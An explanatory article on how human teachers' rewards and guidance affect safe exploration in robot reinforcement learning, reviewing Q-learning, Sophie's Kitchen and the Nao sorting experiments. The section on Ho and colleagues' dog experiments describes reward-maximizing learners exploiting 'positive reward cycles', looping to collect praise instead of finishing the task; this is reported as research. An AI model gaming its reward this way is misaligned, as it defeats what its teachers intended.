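# Human Guidance as Future-Directed Reward in Robot Reinforcement Learning

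## How robots learn by trial and error, and why exploring can be dangerous

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts its later choices to score higher. Roboticists use it for tasks that are hard to program by hand, often with a person, the *teacher*, who watches the robot or program in training, the *learner*, and responds while it practises. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) found that people who controlled a simulated robot's reward used it to encourage future actions as well as to judge past ones. Such messages might help a robot avoid dangerous actions while it is still learning, but how much they help depends on what they change in the learning process.

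### The Q-learning update

For example, a wheeled robot with a gripper might have to carry a mug from a table to a sink. Its *state* at any moment is its own position (at the table, in the middle of the floor or at the sink) and the mug's status (on the table, in the gripper, in the sink or in pieces). Its four *actions* are driving left, driving right, closing the gripper and opening the gripper. After each action it receives a *reward*, a single number. The reward is +1 when the mug lands in the sink, −1 when it breaks on the floor, and −0.04 for any other step, so that a slower delivery earns less total reward. The robot's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each state.

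A good policy must account for more than the next reward, since the +1 comes only at the end of the job. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define the quantity to maximise, the *return*, as the expected value of r₀ + gamma·r₁ + gamma²·r₂ and so on, where r₀ is the next reward and r₁ the one after it. The *discount factor*, gamma, is a number between 0 and 1 that scales a reward down for each step it lies in the future. If gamma is 0, only the next reward counts. If gamma is 0.75, a reward of 1 that is three steps away counts for about 0.42 now, and one ten steps away counts for about 0.06.

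Q-learning, one of the standard algorithms, keeps a *Q-value* for every pair of state and action. The Q-value is the learner's current estimate of the total future reward, discounted in this way, from taking that action in that state. After each step the algorithm corrects one entry. Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, give the correction in its usual form:

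Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + alpha [r + gamma max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

Here s is the old state, a the action, r the reward and s′ the new state. The term max Q(s′,a′) is the highest Q-value among the actions available in the new state. Alpha, the learning rate, sets how far the estimate moves at each correction.

Suppose the robot is in the middle of the floor with the mug in its gripper, and drives right to the sink. That move has a Q-value of 0.2, and the best action at the sink, opening the gripper, has a Q-value of 0.8. Alpha is 0.3 and gamma is 0.75, the values Thomaz and Breazeal (2005) used for their simulated kitchen robot in *Socially Guided Machine Learning*. The reward for the step is −0.04, so the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action is −0.04 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.56. Subtracting the old Q-value leaves 0.36. Multiplying that by alpha gives 0.108, and adding this to the old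 Q-value gives a new one of 0.308.

The reward at the sink spreads backwards this way, one state at a time, and only when the robot passes through the states again. The first successful delivery raises the value of opening the gripper at the sink from 0 to 0.3 but does not change the value of driving across the floor. Thomaz and colleagues list long training times, the slow spread of sparse rewards, and the need for safe exploration among the reasons many people doubt that the method suits robots in complex surroundings.

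*Exploration* means trying actions whose results the learner does not yet know. A learner that always took the action with the highest Q-value could settle early on a poor routine and never find a better one. *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* (Akalin and Loutfi, 2021) describes several ways of balancing exploration against the use of what already works. In the simplest, epsilon-greedy, the learner takes the best-rated action most of the time and, with a small probability epsilon, a random one. If epsilon is 0.1, the mug robot will open its gripper at random on one step in forty, wherever it is. Unless somebody lowers epsilon, it will keep doing so even after hundreds of broken mugs have given that action the lowest rating of the four.

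### Why the mistake comes before the lesson

Before the robot has ever opened its gripper over the bare floor, the Q-value of doing so is whatever the programmer set at the start, say zero, so nothing in the table distinguishes it from a harmless action. When the robot tries it, the mug breaks, the run ends, and the update gives 0 + 0.3 × (−1 − 0) = −0.3. The Q-value falls only after the mug has broken. The small penalty for each step makes early exploration riskier. If the robot has once driven left from that spot without earning anything, the Q-value of driving left has dropped to −0.012, and every untried action, including dropping the mug, now ranks above it.

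Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) point out in *Trial without Error* that, without prior knowledge, a model-free learner will avoid a catastrophic action only after it has tried that action, or a similar one, and experienced the result. A model-free learner, such as Q-learning, stores values without building a model of how the world responds. If it estimates those values from general features of the situation, it may apply what it learned from breaking a mug to a wine glass, but it must still break the mug first. The programmer could give opening the gripper away from the sink a low starting value in the table, but that is prior knowledge from a person who had already thought of the accident.

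Learners that build a model are a partial exception, because they can in principle predict a fall without causing one. Saunders and colleagues grant that they have some advantages here. García and Fernández are less hopeful, because a robot that explores aggressively to build an accurate model runs the same risks while it gathers the data.

In a simulator, this need not matter much, because a mug broken in one run is whole again in the next. Saunders and colleagues remark that researchers who train programs on Atari video games do not mind if the player dies millions of times during learning. On a physical robot, each trial takes real time, and Akalin and Loutfi point out that long interaction wears out the hardware and tires the people involved. Some errors also end the training. García and Fernández give the example of a robot helicopter, which cannot recover by itself after a crash, so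 no later action can make up for the bad one.

An obvious remedy is therefore to train the robot in simulation before moving to the real machine. Akalin and Loutfi describe how engineers try to make the learned policy transfer by randomly varying the simulator until the policy succeeds across many versions of it. But simulators model human behaviour badly, and Saunders and colleagues argue that safety matters most in tasks that involve people. So a robot that will share a kitchen with a family will have to do some of its learning there.

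### What counts as unsafe exploration

*Unsafe exploration* is exploration that harms the robot, objects or people during training, however the final policy behaves. In *A Human-Centered Safe Robot Reinforcement Learning Framework with Interactive Behaviors*, Gu, Kshirsagar and colleagues (2023) say that a robot in a new environment should protect itself and its surroundings, including anyone else who acts there. Clumsy exploration is not unsafe unless it causes harm. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a car that may drive slowly while it learns but must not hit a pedestrian, even at the start of training.

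*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) separates harm from reward by scoring every step twice, with a reward for progress on the task and a cost for danger. In each training episode, the expected discounted cost must stay at or below a fixed budget d. The reward may fall short of what the best safe policy would earn, and the sum of these shortfalls over all episodes is the *cumulative regret*. A budget above zero allows some expected cost, so this standard of safety is looser than that of Saunders and colleagues, who call a learner safe only if it never takes a catastrophic action during training. Allowing some expected cost may be sensible when the harm is breakages and scratches, but it is much harder to defend when bystanders could be injured.

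The formula also helps to separate three measures that are easy to confuse. The first is harmful events during training. The budget limits these, and in practice researchers count crashes, collisions or forbidden actions. The second is speed of learning, which is the number of trials or hours the learner needs to reach a given standard. Slow learning leads to a large cumulative regret. The third is success after training, which is how well the finished policy does the job.

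Two mug-carrying robots might both learn to deliver 95 of every 100 mugs, one after 200 practice runs and 30 broken mugs, the other after 600 runs and two broken mugs. Their final success rates are equal and the first learns faster, so only a count of breakages shows that the second learns more safely. Faster learning can also be safer. If a teacher halves the number of runs and the rate of breakage per run stays the same, the number of breakages halves too. Each experiment needs to check that rate, because learning curves alone don't show it. Final scores are also a poor substitute for counting breakages. García and Fernández mention a 2009 helicopter control competition that ranked entrants on their performance after the learning phase, which is at best indirect evidence about crashes during it.

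### Changing the goal or changing the exploration

García and Fernández divide safe reinforcement learning methods into those that change what the learner optimises and those that keep the same goal but change how the learner explores.

Methods that change the learner's goal make it account for risk. The learner may maximise its worst possible return instead of its average one, subtract a penalty for risk from the expected return, or maximise the return subject to constraints. An example in the survey, taken from a 1994 paper by Heger, shows how this can change which policy is chosen. With gamma at 0.75, one policy has an expected return of 312.5 and a worst case of 45.5, while another has an expected return and a worst case of 311.5. The first policy is better by one point if the goal is to maximise the expected return, but the second is better if the goal is to maximise the worst case.

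Most of these methods aim to produce a safe policy by the end of training, but many require the robot to encounter danger before it can estimate the risk. One approach in the survey penalises the probability of ending in an error state, but the learner can estimate that probability only by visiting error states repeatedly. Constrained methods reduce this problem by confining exploration to policies that satisfy the constraints.

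Methods that change how a robot explores either use a measure of risk to guide its choice of actions or draw on outside knowledge. García and Fernández hold that in high-risk settings a learner cannot avoid every undesirable situation without some outside knowledge. A programmer can supply this before training, as starting values or recorded demonstrations, but later exploration takes the learner into states that the starting knowledge did not cover, where it does not know how to act. This is the argument for having a teacher present during training. García and Fernández's survey calls this kind of human guidance teacher advice, and includes Thomaz and Breazeal's work in that category. A teacher can make exploration safer by steering the learner towards promising states, which reduces the amount of trial and error, and by supplying a safe action when danger is near.

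Belonging to this family is weak evidence that a method prevents harm. García and Fernández say that some of the approaches were not designed for safety but have properties that suit it. They add that constant watching by a teacher takes time and money, and that the methods in which the teacher decides when to give advice offer no rule for choosing the best moment. The families also overlap. Wendl and colleagues set a constraint on cost but also draw on outside knowledge, in the form of a cautious backup policy learned from earlier data or in a simulator. At every step, their algorithm adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost to come, and it hands control to the backup policy when the sum reaches the budget, without a person watching.

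### Feedback, guidance and intervention

Researchers use the words for a teacher's contributions loosely, and Najar and Chetouani complain that "feedback" and "advice" have each covered several different things. They write, "Guidance informs about future actions whereas feedback informs about past ones." *Feedback* is a teacher's judgement of what the learner has already done, such as pressing a button for "good" after the mug robot sets the mug down in the sink. *Guidance* is a message about what the learner should do next, such as pointing at the mug while the robot is at the table and has not yet moved. Najar and Chetouani use "guidance" narrowly, to mean cutting the available actions down to a few. Other authors use it more broadly. *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (2025), for instance, applies it to any method in which human input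 biases exploration.

*Intervention* means blocking or replacing the learner's action, or taking over the controls for a time. For example, if the robot begins to open its gripper while holding a mug over the floor, the teacher can hold the gripper shut by remote control. An intervention changes what happens even if the robot learns nothing from it, whereas guidance protects the mug only if the robot follows it, and feedback on a dropped mug comes too late to save it. *UniIntervene++* (2026), a paper on robots that train in the real world, describes human interventions as useful when exploration becomes "unsafe or unproductive". Because some interventions only address unproductive exploration, their number doesn't measure how often the robot was in danger.

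The phrase *future-directed reward* has two senses. It can mean a teacher's message, a reward sent to encourage or discourage a coming action, which some authors call anticipatory reward. It can also mean a number inside the algorithm that changes the value of coming actions. García and Fernández describe a system from 2004 in which a teacher's rules raised or lowered the values of the available actions by a constant amount, just before the learner picked the action with the highest value. A programmer can write such numbers in advance, so no teacher needs to be present while the robot learns. A teacher's message about the next action can also be used without turning it into a number, because the learner can treat it as a limit on which actions it may choose.

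Ordinary Q-learning looks ahead through the term gamma max Q(s′,a′), but it always credits the reward r to the action just taken, so it can't apply a teacher's reward to a future action. Suppose the robot has driven away from the table with an empty gripper, and the teacher sends +1 to mean "go back and fetch the mug". If every Q-value is still zero and the program adds the teacher's reward to the −0.04 for the step, the update raises the value of driving away from the mug to 0.288 and leaves the value of fetching it at zero. Thomaz and Breazeal wrote in 2005 that researchers had long discussed delayed reward, which arrives some time after the action that earned it, but that rewarding an action the learner is about to take was new.

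By then, people had been controlling the reward signals of learning machines for some years. In *Cobot* (2000), Isbell, Shelton and colleagues let users of LambdaMOO, a text-based online world, reward and punish a software agent that proposed topics and introduced strangers to each other. Over five months, 254 users sent it 3,171 rewards and punishments. The program credited each one to the agent's current action and passed it back to earlier actions, as it would any other reward. In *Robotic clicker training* (2002), Kaplan, Oudeyer and Kubinyi used a method from professional animal trainers to teach Sony's robot dog AIBO. Thomaz and colleagues observed that most such work treated the human signal as indistinguishable from feedback from the environment, and assumed that people would send the kind of signal the algorithm was designed for.

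## How people use a reward button

To test that assumption, Thomaz and colleagues built *Sophie's Kitchen*, a computer game in which a simulated robot called Sophie learns to bake a cake while a person watches and sends it rewards.

### Sophie's Kitchen

The robot stands in the middle of a ring formed by a shelf, a table and an oven. The five objects are flour, eggs, a spoon, a bowl and a baking tray. The robot can turn left or right, pick up an object from the place it is facing, put down what it holds, or use the held object on another one, such as the flour on the bowl. It can hold only one object at a time. The contents of the bowl and the tray also change during baking. The bowl, for instance, may hold flour, eggs, both or a mixed batter. The combinations of positions and contents come to about 10,000 states, with 2 to 7 available actions in each.

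To bake the cake, the robot must put the flour and eggs in the bowl, stir them with the spoon, pour the batter into the tray and put the tray in the oven. Thomaz's 2006 doctoral thesis, also called *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, lists one successful sequence of 28 actions. Some mistakes, such as putting the eggs or the spoon in the oven, count as disasters, which give a reward of −1, end the attempt and return everything to the shelf. Every other step that doesn't reach the goal gives a reward of −0.04.

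Sophie learns by ordinary Q-learning, with the same settings as the mug robot. With gamma at 0.75, a reward of 1 for the finished cake is worth about 0.0004 at the first of the 28 actions, a hundredth of the penalty for a single step. The reward for the cake therefore gives the learner almost no guidance on how to begin, and most of that guidance has to come from the teacher's rewards along the way.

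A teacher sends a reward by pressing the mouse button and dragging. Dragging up makes a green bar and dragging down makes a red one, and the reward can take any value between −1 and 1. Sophie pauses briefly after each action but does not wait for a reward. If the teacher starts the drag on an object, the game attaches the reward to that object. The learning algorithm does not use this attachment and credits the reward to the last action as usual. Thomaz and colleagues recorded the object rewards solely to learn what people were trying to communicate.

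### Rewards for an empty bowl

Eighteen people from the MIT campus played the game. They rated their experience with machine learning at 3.7 out of 7 on average, so they were not complete novices. They had to train Sophie until it could bake the cake alone, and they earned more money if it did well. Under the written instructions, they could only give Sophie feedback, not tell it what to do. Seventeen of the 18 taught it the task. But a software error cut four sessions short, and some results cover only the 13 people who finished the complete task.

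Feedback should concern the object that the robot has just used, but eight people gave fewer than half of their object rewards for that object. Thomaz and colleagues then looked at a narrower case, in which the robot is facing the shelf and the teacher gives a positive reward for an empty bowl or tray on it. They took such a reward to mean "pick this up", because an empty bowl on a shelf is not an achievement to reward. Fifteen of the 18 people gave rewards of this kind. In interviews afterwards, many said that they had used object rewards to show which object the robot should or should not use next.

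Thomaz and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they argue that these rewards could only be guidance, on the grounds that an empty bowl or tray on the shelf belongs to no desired sequence beyond the starting state. In the 28-action sequence, the empty tray stays on the shelf until the twentieth action, and the robot turns back to the shelf four times before picking it up. A teacher might reward the tray to praise the robot for turning back, though this would be an odd choice, since a click anywhere else would have sent a general reward.

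A more serious weakness is that the study has no baseline. Every attempt starts with the bowl and the tray empty on the shelf, and every disaster puts them back there. Someone clicking on objects at random would click one of them fairly often, and a person needed to do so only occasionally to count among the 15. Thomaz and colleagues report that well over half of the participants gave a substantial percentage of their bowl and tray rewards while these objects were empty on the shelf, but they do not compare that percentage with what random clicking would produce.

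Some participants said in the interviews that they had not understood what object rewards meant to the robot. The instructions said that clicking on an object was like telling the robot, "Hey Sophie, this is what I'm talking about", which could refer to the next step as easily as the last. A confused person trying out the five objects would also give few rewards to the one last used, so the result for the eight people could reflect either confusion or an attempt to guide the robot's next step. The empty-bowl test separates these explanations better because it counts only positive rewards for objects the robot needed to fetch.

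The interviews also give some support to the guidance interpretation. The experimenters asked no set questions, so people who talked about guiding the robot brought it up themselves. But everybody had just filled in a questionnaire, which Thomaz reproduces, and its statement "The robot character understood where I was trying to direct it" may have suggested the idea, or at least the vocabulary. The questionnaire could not have affected the clicks, because people made them before they saw it.

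Most of these people probably tried to guide the robot at some point, but it is less certain how many did so regularly. It is also impossible to tell from the study what share of all rewards was future-directed, because a general reward doesn't indicate whether it refers to the last action or the next one.

Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2012), in *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended*, noticed the same tendency during informal tests of TAMER, a program that learns to predict its teacher's rewards and chooses the actions it expects to be rewarded most. They suggest a different reason, that people may be judging what they think the robot intends. Similarly, an adult who sees a child walking towards a dangerous street will call out sharply, although the child has not yet done anything wrong.

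That explanation fits warnings better than it fits the empty bowl. When Sophie faced the shelf in the first study, nothing in its behaviour showed which object it would take, so people had no particular intention to approve of. In a later experiment, Thomaz made it look at objects before choosing. The difference matters when designing a learner, because a judgement of an intention refers to the action the robot is about to take, whereas guidance can refer to one it would not otherwise have chosen.

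### When the algorithm credits the wrong action

Suppose Sophie is facing the shelf at the start of an attempt, picks up the flour and puts it down again. The teacher then drags a full green bar on the empty bowl to mean "use the bowl next". As with the mug robot, the algorithm credits the reward to the action just taken. If all the Q-values are still zero and we ignore the small step penalty, the value of putting down the flour rises to 0.3, while the value of picking up the bowl stays at zero. The next time Sophie is holding the flour at the shelf, putting it down will be the highest-rated action, ahead of carrying it to the table.

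The error then spreads to earlier actions, as a correct lesson would. If the robot picks up the flour again, it reaches a state whose best action is worth 0.3, so the value of picking up the flour rises to 0.3 × 0.75 × 0.3, or about 0.07. Picking up the flour now ranks above picking up the bowl. The robot puts the flour down a second time. The teacher sees that the bowl has not moved and, with no reason to suspect a misunderstanding, repeats the message more firmly. This makes the error worse by raising the value of putting down the flour to about 0.53.

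A misread warning does less damage. Suppose Sophie turns to the oven holding the spoon, and the teacher sends −1 to mean "don't put that in". The algorithm credits the −1 to the turn, whose value falls to −0.3. Putting the spoon in the oven keeps its value of zero, so the robot is no less likely to do it next. On later attempts, however, the robot will be less likely to turn to the oven with the spoon, which makes the mistake itself less likely. This benefit depends on the table having separate entries for the spoon and the tray. A learner that generalised from one object to another might become less likely to turn to the oven at all, which it must do to bake a cake.

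Sophie also loses feedback when a teacher sends more than one reward during a single step, because it registers only the latest. If a teacher sends −1 for the last action and then +1 for the next one, the algorithm discards the −1 and credits the +1 to the last action.

### Praise, persistence and giving up

On average, 69.8% of the rewards people gave in the first study were positive. A robot deserves more praise as it improves, so Thomaz and colleagues also looked at the first quarter of each session, before Sophie was behaving correctly. Even then, most people gave more positive than negative rewards.

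They proposed two explanations. People may treat the robot as a social being that needs encouragement, and several participants said they expected it to learn better from praise. Or people may give up on negative rewards because the robot seems to ignore them. A Q-learner that receives −1 lowers a number in its table but doesn't visibly react.

Later experiments with Sophie lend some support to both. MacQuarrie (2012), summarising a 2008 paper by Thomaz and Breazeal, reports that positive and negative rewards evened out once people had a separate way to reward the robot itself, as one would expect if some of the praise had been encouragement. Thomaz also changed the robot so that it responded to a negative reward by undoing its last action where it could, such as putting down an object it had just picked up. Sophie then had significantly fewer failures during training and needed fewer actions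 to learn the task. Having fewer failures matters for safe exploration, but the improvement came from how the robot responded to negative rewards, so it does not show that people had been holding them back.

Researchers have also found a positive bias in feedback to other learners. Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025), in *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, cite an experiment by Knox and Stone in which 17% of participants kept giving positive feedback to a program that played Tetris terribly. In their own pilot study, 14 people judged recordings of a robot arm moving a soft toy. Each person saw two successes and two failures for each of two robots, one with a cute face and one with a plainer face, so any excess of praise could not be due to the robots improving. The average ratio of positive to negative feedback was 2.65 for the cute robot and 1.71 for the other.

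The difference between the faces was not statistically significant (p = 0.061). Averaging the ratios biases the result upwards. For example, if one person gives twice as much praise as blame and another gives half as much praise as blame, their average ratio is 1.25, although together they are balanced. The ratios are also hard to interpret because a failed run may contain several good movements. The pilot's results fit the earlier findings but add only a little to them.

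When people give more praise than criticism, a learner that interprets rewards literally can collect more reward by going round in circles than by finishing the task. The surplus of praise may also indicate a safety problem, because a teacher reluctant to send negative rewards will send fewer warnings.

The number of rewards per action rose over the first three quarters of training, although Thomaz and colleagues had expected people to tire of the game and send fewer. It averaged 0.77 over whole sessions, and by the third quarter many people were sending about one reward per action or more. Thomaz and colleagues attributed this to people's changing idea of how the robot learned. Several participants described it as learning in stages, with sudden large improvements, and said they gave more rewards once they realised that their rewards were working. Alternatively, people who liked to praise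 the robot may have found more to praise as it improved. This rise in rewards is a poor fit for Q-learning, which benefits more from rewards early in training than from later ones.

Many people tried object rewards at first but used them much less in the last quarter of training. In interviews, they said these rewards "did not seem to be working". They were right, since an object reward had exactly the same effect as any other. Some of the decline may have come from the robot needing less direction as it improved, but the interviews suggest that people gave up because they noticed the rewards had no special effect. If so, a system that doesn't use guidance will soon receive less of it, and records from late in training will understate people's interest in guiding the robot.

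### Reward as a message or as a payment

Even when a teacher's reward refers to the last action, the algorithm may use it in a way the teacher didn't intend. Q-learning treats reward as a quantity to accumulate, but a teacher may give +1 as a message that the action was right. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) designed experiments to test whether people intend reward as reinforcement or communication.

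The two are equivalent for a single choice but differ when a task has several steps. Ho and colleagues used a three-by-three garden of tiles in which a virtual dog starts at the bottom left and must reach a house at the top right. The dog should take the path, which goes up two tiles and then right two, and stay out of the flowerbeds on the other four tiles.

Suppose the owner gives +1 for each correct step and −1 for each wrong one. A dog that treats these as messages about its steps learns the route, but one that tries to collect as much reward as possible can do better by walking up twice and right once, then returning to its starting point through the flowerbeds by walking down twice and left once. If the owner rewards the last step because the dog is leaving the flowerbeds, the round trip earns four rewards and two punishments, a net reward of +2, and the dog can repeat it. Ho and colleagues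 call this a *positive reward cycle*. An owner who expected the dog to maximize its reward should prevent the cycle by giving smaller rewards for the steps along the route or larger punishments for the detour.

A learner that reads rewards as messages needs a different calculation. Ho and colleagues have it work out which policy the teacher is probably trying to teach:

P(π\* | h) ∝ P(π\*) × ∏ P(fᵢ | sᵢ, aᵢ, π\*)

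Here π\* is a possible target policy and h is the history so far. P(π\*) is how likely that policy seemed before any feedback. Each term in the product is the probability that a teacher with that target would have given feedback fᵢ after seeing action aᵢ in state sᵢ. The formula doesn't add up rewards, so extra praise gives the learner no reason to repeat a loop of actions.

In the first experiment, 39 people watched 24 different dogs take one step each and responded to each step on a scale from −1 (a mild electric shock) to +1 (treats), with scolding, nothing and praise in between. The 24 steps covered every possible move, so each person's responses formed a complete reward function. Thirty-six of the 39 people created at least one positive reward cycle, a loop of moves whose rewards add up to more than zero. The six-step walk through the flowerbeds earned a total of 1.20 on average.

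Ho and colleagues counted a cycle through the flowerbeds only if the person also thought that a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by three praises to nothing at all, and 32 of the 39 said it would. About as many people rewarded any step onto a path tile, even one away from the house, as rewarded only the correct steps. If every step onto a path tile was rewarded, a dog could gain net reward just by walking back and forth. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015), an earlier report of the same experiment, describes only one participant whose rewards followed the pattern that a reward-collecting learner would need.

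The type of reward made little difference to how many people produced cycles. Ho and colleagues let one group of 40 people respond only physically, with options ranging from a shock to a biscuit, and 36 of them produced cycles. In another group of 40, who could respond only with words, 35 did.

The weakest support comes from a second pair of experiments, in which people taught one dog over several days. Ho and colleagues had programmed the dog to improve no matter what the teacher did, and then to walk the six-step tour. After two days of perfect behaviour, 37 people still gave the tour a positive total, 0.67 on average. After seven perfect days, another 41 people gave it 0.19, which is not reliably different from zero. People do seem to taper their rewards, as they would have to if they were using them as incentives. Ho and colleagues argue that correct steps still earned clearly positive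 rewards and that other cycles may have remained. People using rewards to send messages would also naturally taper them, since a dog that already knows the way needs less instruction.

Another objection to the early experiments is that people might think of rewards as payments and fail to foresee the cycle. Someone who looks only one step ahead would reward each correct step, as would a teacher who uses rewards as messages. To answer this objection, an experiment has to show people a learner exploiting their rewards and give them a chance to change those rewards.

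In the third set of experiments, people trained a learner that responded to their rewards. Each of the three versions had 180 participants, and training lasted ten days of up to ten steps each. Of the six learning programs, four collected rewards, including two forms of Q-learning, and two inferred the teacher's target. Tests with simulated teachers had already shown that all six could learn from the right scheme of rewards.

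The programs that were best at maximising reward tended to be the hardest to teach. People got every kind of learner to keep to the path, but those with a reward-collecting learner were much less successful at getting it into the house, because it stayed outside to earn more praise. They did not respond by cutting the rewards for the steps along the way, which in the first version did not differ detectably between the reward-collectors and the learners that inferred the target (p = 0.86). The result was much the same when the dog never took random actions, and when the learner was presented as a four-year-old boy who had to reach the bathroom without walking mud across the carpet.

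This is good evidence that people do not naturally design rewards for a learner that collects them, but weaker evidence about what they have in mind instead. People who keep giving the same rewards may mean them as communication, or they may just be confused, since ten short days may be too few to work out what has gone wrong and how to fix it. The distinction may not matter much to a robot designer, because a learner that takes the rewards at face value goes wrong in either case.

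*Punishment*, a later study of punishment among people by Sarin, Ho and colleagues, found that people expect a punishment that clearly communicates disapproval but imposes no loss on the offender to work as well as one that does impose a loss. This supports the communication account, but the study concerns only what people expect to work, and two of its four authors had also worked on the dog experiments.

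None of this shows how often people reward actions that have not happened yet. In Ho and colleagues' experiments, a person could respond only after the dog had moved, and the program that inferred the teacher's target treated every response as referring to that move. If the same program interpreted the rewards given to Sophie, surplus praise would not mislead it, but it would still treat a reward on the empty bowl as a sign that putting down the flour had been correct.

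## A separate channel for guidance

Thomaz and Breazeal revised Sophie's Kitchen so that the teacher could send guidance separately from reward. The left mouse button still sends a reward, but the teacher can no longer attach it to an object. Right-clicking an object draws a yellow square on it, which means that Sophie should do something with that object next.

### A click that narrows the choice

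Each cycle of the revised program starts with a 1.5-second pause in which the teacher can click an object. After a click, the program lists the available actions that involve that object and picks one at random. Without a click, it picks at random among the actions with the highest or nearly highest Q-values. Sophie carries out the action, the teacher has a moment to send a reward, and the program updates that action's Q-value with the usual formula. A click registers only if Sophie is facing the object, and the teacher cannot click on a place, such as the oven.

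This fixes the problem with the empty bowl. Suppose Sophie has again put the flour back on the shelf, and the teacher now clicks on the bowl to get Sophie to take it. With Sophie's hands empty, picking up the bowl is the only action that involves it, so Sophie picks it up. If the teacher then sends +1, the reward arrives after the action it was meant for and raises the value of picking up the bowl instead of the value of putting down the flour.

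The click only determines which action Sophie tries next, and so which Q-value the program will update. It is not part of the reward r in the formula and does not itself change any Q-value. If the teacher guides Sophie to the bowl and then sends no reward, the step penalty lowers the value of picking it up by 0.012. Guidance through clicks cannot create the reward cycles that Ho and colleagues found, because a click carries no reward. But it has no lasting effect unless a reward follows, either at once or later in the attempt. Q-learning can handle actions that somebody else has chosen, because its update uses the value of the best next action in the table, whatever the robot does next.

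The program selects actions by object, without checking whether they are safe. Suppose the mug robot is in the middle of the floor with the mug in its gripper, and the teacher uses the same kind of click on the mug to mean "be careful with that". Driving left or right doesn't count as an action on the mug, because it moves the robot. That leaves closing the gripper, which is already closed, and opening it, which drops the mug. The robot picks one of the two at random, so the mug has an even chance of breaking. Without the click, an untrained robot would have opened its gripper one time in four, and a trained one, with epsilon at 0.1, one time in forty.

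That teacher misunderstood what a click does, but a sensible click can go wrong too. If a teacher clicks on a knife so that the robot will put it away, the list still includes every other use of the knife. The robot then chooses from the list at random and ignores the Q-values it has learned, so an action that has ended in disaster fifty times is as likely to be chosen as any other. The program could instead choose the action on the list with the highest Q-value, which would prevent repeated accidents but not first ones.

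### Two tests in the kitchen

Thomaz ran the first test alone, as an expert teacher. She trained 20 fresh copies of Sophie on a simplified task without the spoon, ten with rewards only and ten with both rewards and guidance. She sent a reward after every action in both conditions, and in the guidance condition she also clicked on the right object at every opportunity. In the second test, ordinary people trained Sophie on the full task, 11 with guidance and 17 without.

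| Average per training session | Thomaz, rewards only | Thomaz, with guidance | Ordinary users, rewards only | Ordinary users, with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 6.4 | 4.5 | 28.5 | 14.6 |
| Actions | 151.5 | 92.6 | 816.4 | 368 |
| Failed attempts | 4.4 | 2.3 | 18.9 | 11.8 |
| Failed attempts before the first success | 4.2 | 2.3 | 18.7 | 11.0 |
| Different states visited | 43.5 | 25.9 | 124.4 | 62.7 |
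| Failed attempts per 100 actions | 2.9 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 3.2 |

The last row is the average number of failed attempts divided by the average number of actions. All the other differences were statistically significant, although Thomaz used one-tailed tests, which count a change only in the expected direction and so reach significance more easily.

Guidance was clearly associated with faster learning, but its effect on safety is less simple. Among ordinary users, guided robots had 38% fewer failed attempts but took 55% fewer actions, so they had more failures per 100 actions. They had fewer failures overall because their training was less than half as long, and there is no sign that their individual actions were safer.

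The rise in the failure rate may be partly misleading. Nearly all failures came before the first success, and the people without guidance kept practising for longer after it. They had almost ten attempts that did not end in failure, against about three in the guided group, which lowers their average failure rate. Thomaz does not report how many actions each group needed before its first success, which would allow a fairer comparison. The best available measure is probably the number of failures before the first success, which was 41% lower with guidance. That reduction would be worthwhile if the failures were broken mugs, but a robot that has 11 disasters before it first succeeds is still far too dangerous to train around people.

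It is also unclear how much of the difference came from guidance, because Thomaz does not say that she assigned people to the two groups at random. She describes random assignment for her later online experiments, but for this one she writes that she recruited "additional people" to play with guidance, so the comparison group may have come from the first study, in which 17 of the 18 people taught Sophie the task. If so, the two groups played at different times and with different instructions, and the people without guidance spent some of their effort on object rewards that trained the wrong actions. The two groups may also have differed in patience or in their experience of machine learning.

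These differences could explain part of the improvement, but probably not all of it. The number of actions fell by more than half, and Thomaz achieved a 39% reduction when she did all the training herself. Her test had the same teacher in both conditions, but she knew which result she hoped for and designed the procedure to show the most that guidance could achieve.

Guidance seems to have saved time mainly by keeping Sophie from wandering. Thomaz counted a state as good if it lay on a route to the finished cake that was at most 25% longer than the shortest one. Sophie spent 72.4% of its time in good states with guidance, compared with 60.3% without. Good states can still be dangerous, because every such route requires Sophie to hold the eggs at some point, and it is then one turn away from the oven, where eggs cause a disaster.

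### Guidance for a physical robot

Suay and Chernova (2011), in *Effect of human guidance and state space size on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, tried the method on a Nao, a small humanoid robot. The robot sat at a table and had to sort magnetic objects into two cups, one for plain objects and one for patterned ones. It had eleven possible actions. It could take a picture of the object or make one of five movements with either arm. Each hand could reach only one of the cups, so if the robot picked up an object with the wrong hand, it had to put the object down and pick it up with the other. Suay (2016) describes the experiment in more detail in a doctoral thesis.

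The teacher watched through a webcam and gave guidance by clicking on one of five marked regions, three on the table and one at each of the robot's shoulders. Each click narrowed the robot's choice from eleven actions to between two and five. Suay and Chernova first used Thomaz and Breazeal's rule for choosing actions when there was no guidance, but the robot took more than 80 minutes to learn even the easier version of the task. They replaced the rule with epsilon-greedy choice, which they also used when there was guidance. This removes one danger in Sophie's program, because the Nao usually takes the best-rated action that the click allows.

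The task had two versions. In the small one, the robot's camera program classed each object as plain or patterned, which gave 360 possible states. In the large one, it described each object by four rougher measurements, such as smoothness and apparent area, which gave 6,480 states. Suay did all the teaching and, for each version, completed three training runs with guidance and three without.

In the large version, training took 31 minutes on average with guidance and 55 without, and the number of actions fell from 367 to 201. In the small version, it took 14 minutes with guidance and 18 without, a 22% reduction, although Suay's text gives 28%.

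Suay and Chernova conclude that guidance helps more when there are more states. Their results support this only on some measures. The time saved doubled from 22% in the small version to 44% in the large one, but the saving in actions rose only from 39% to 45%, and the reduction in states visited fell from 48% to 38%. With three runs per condition, differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

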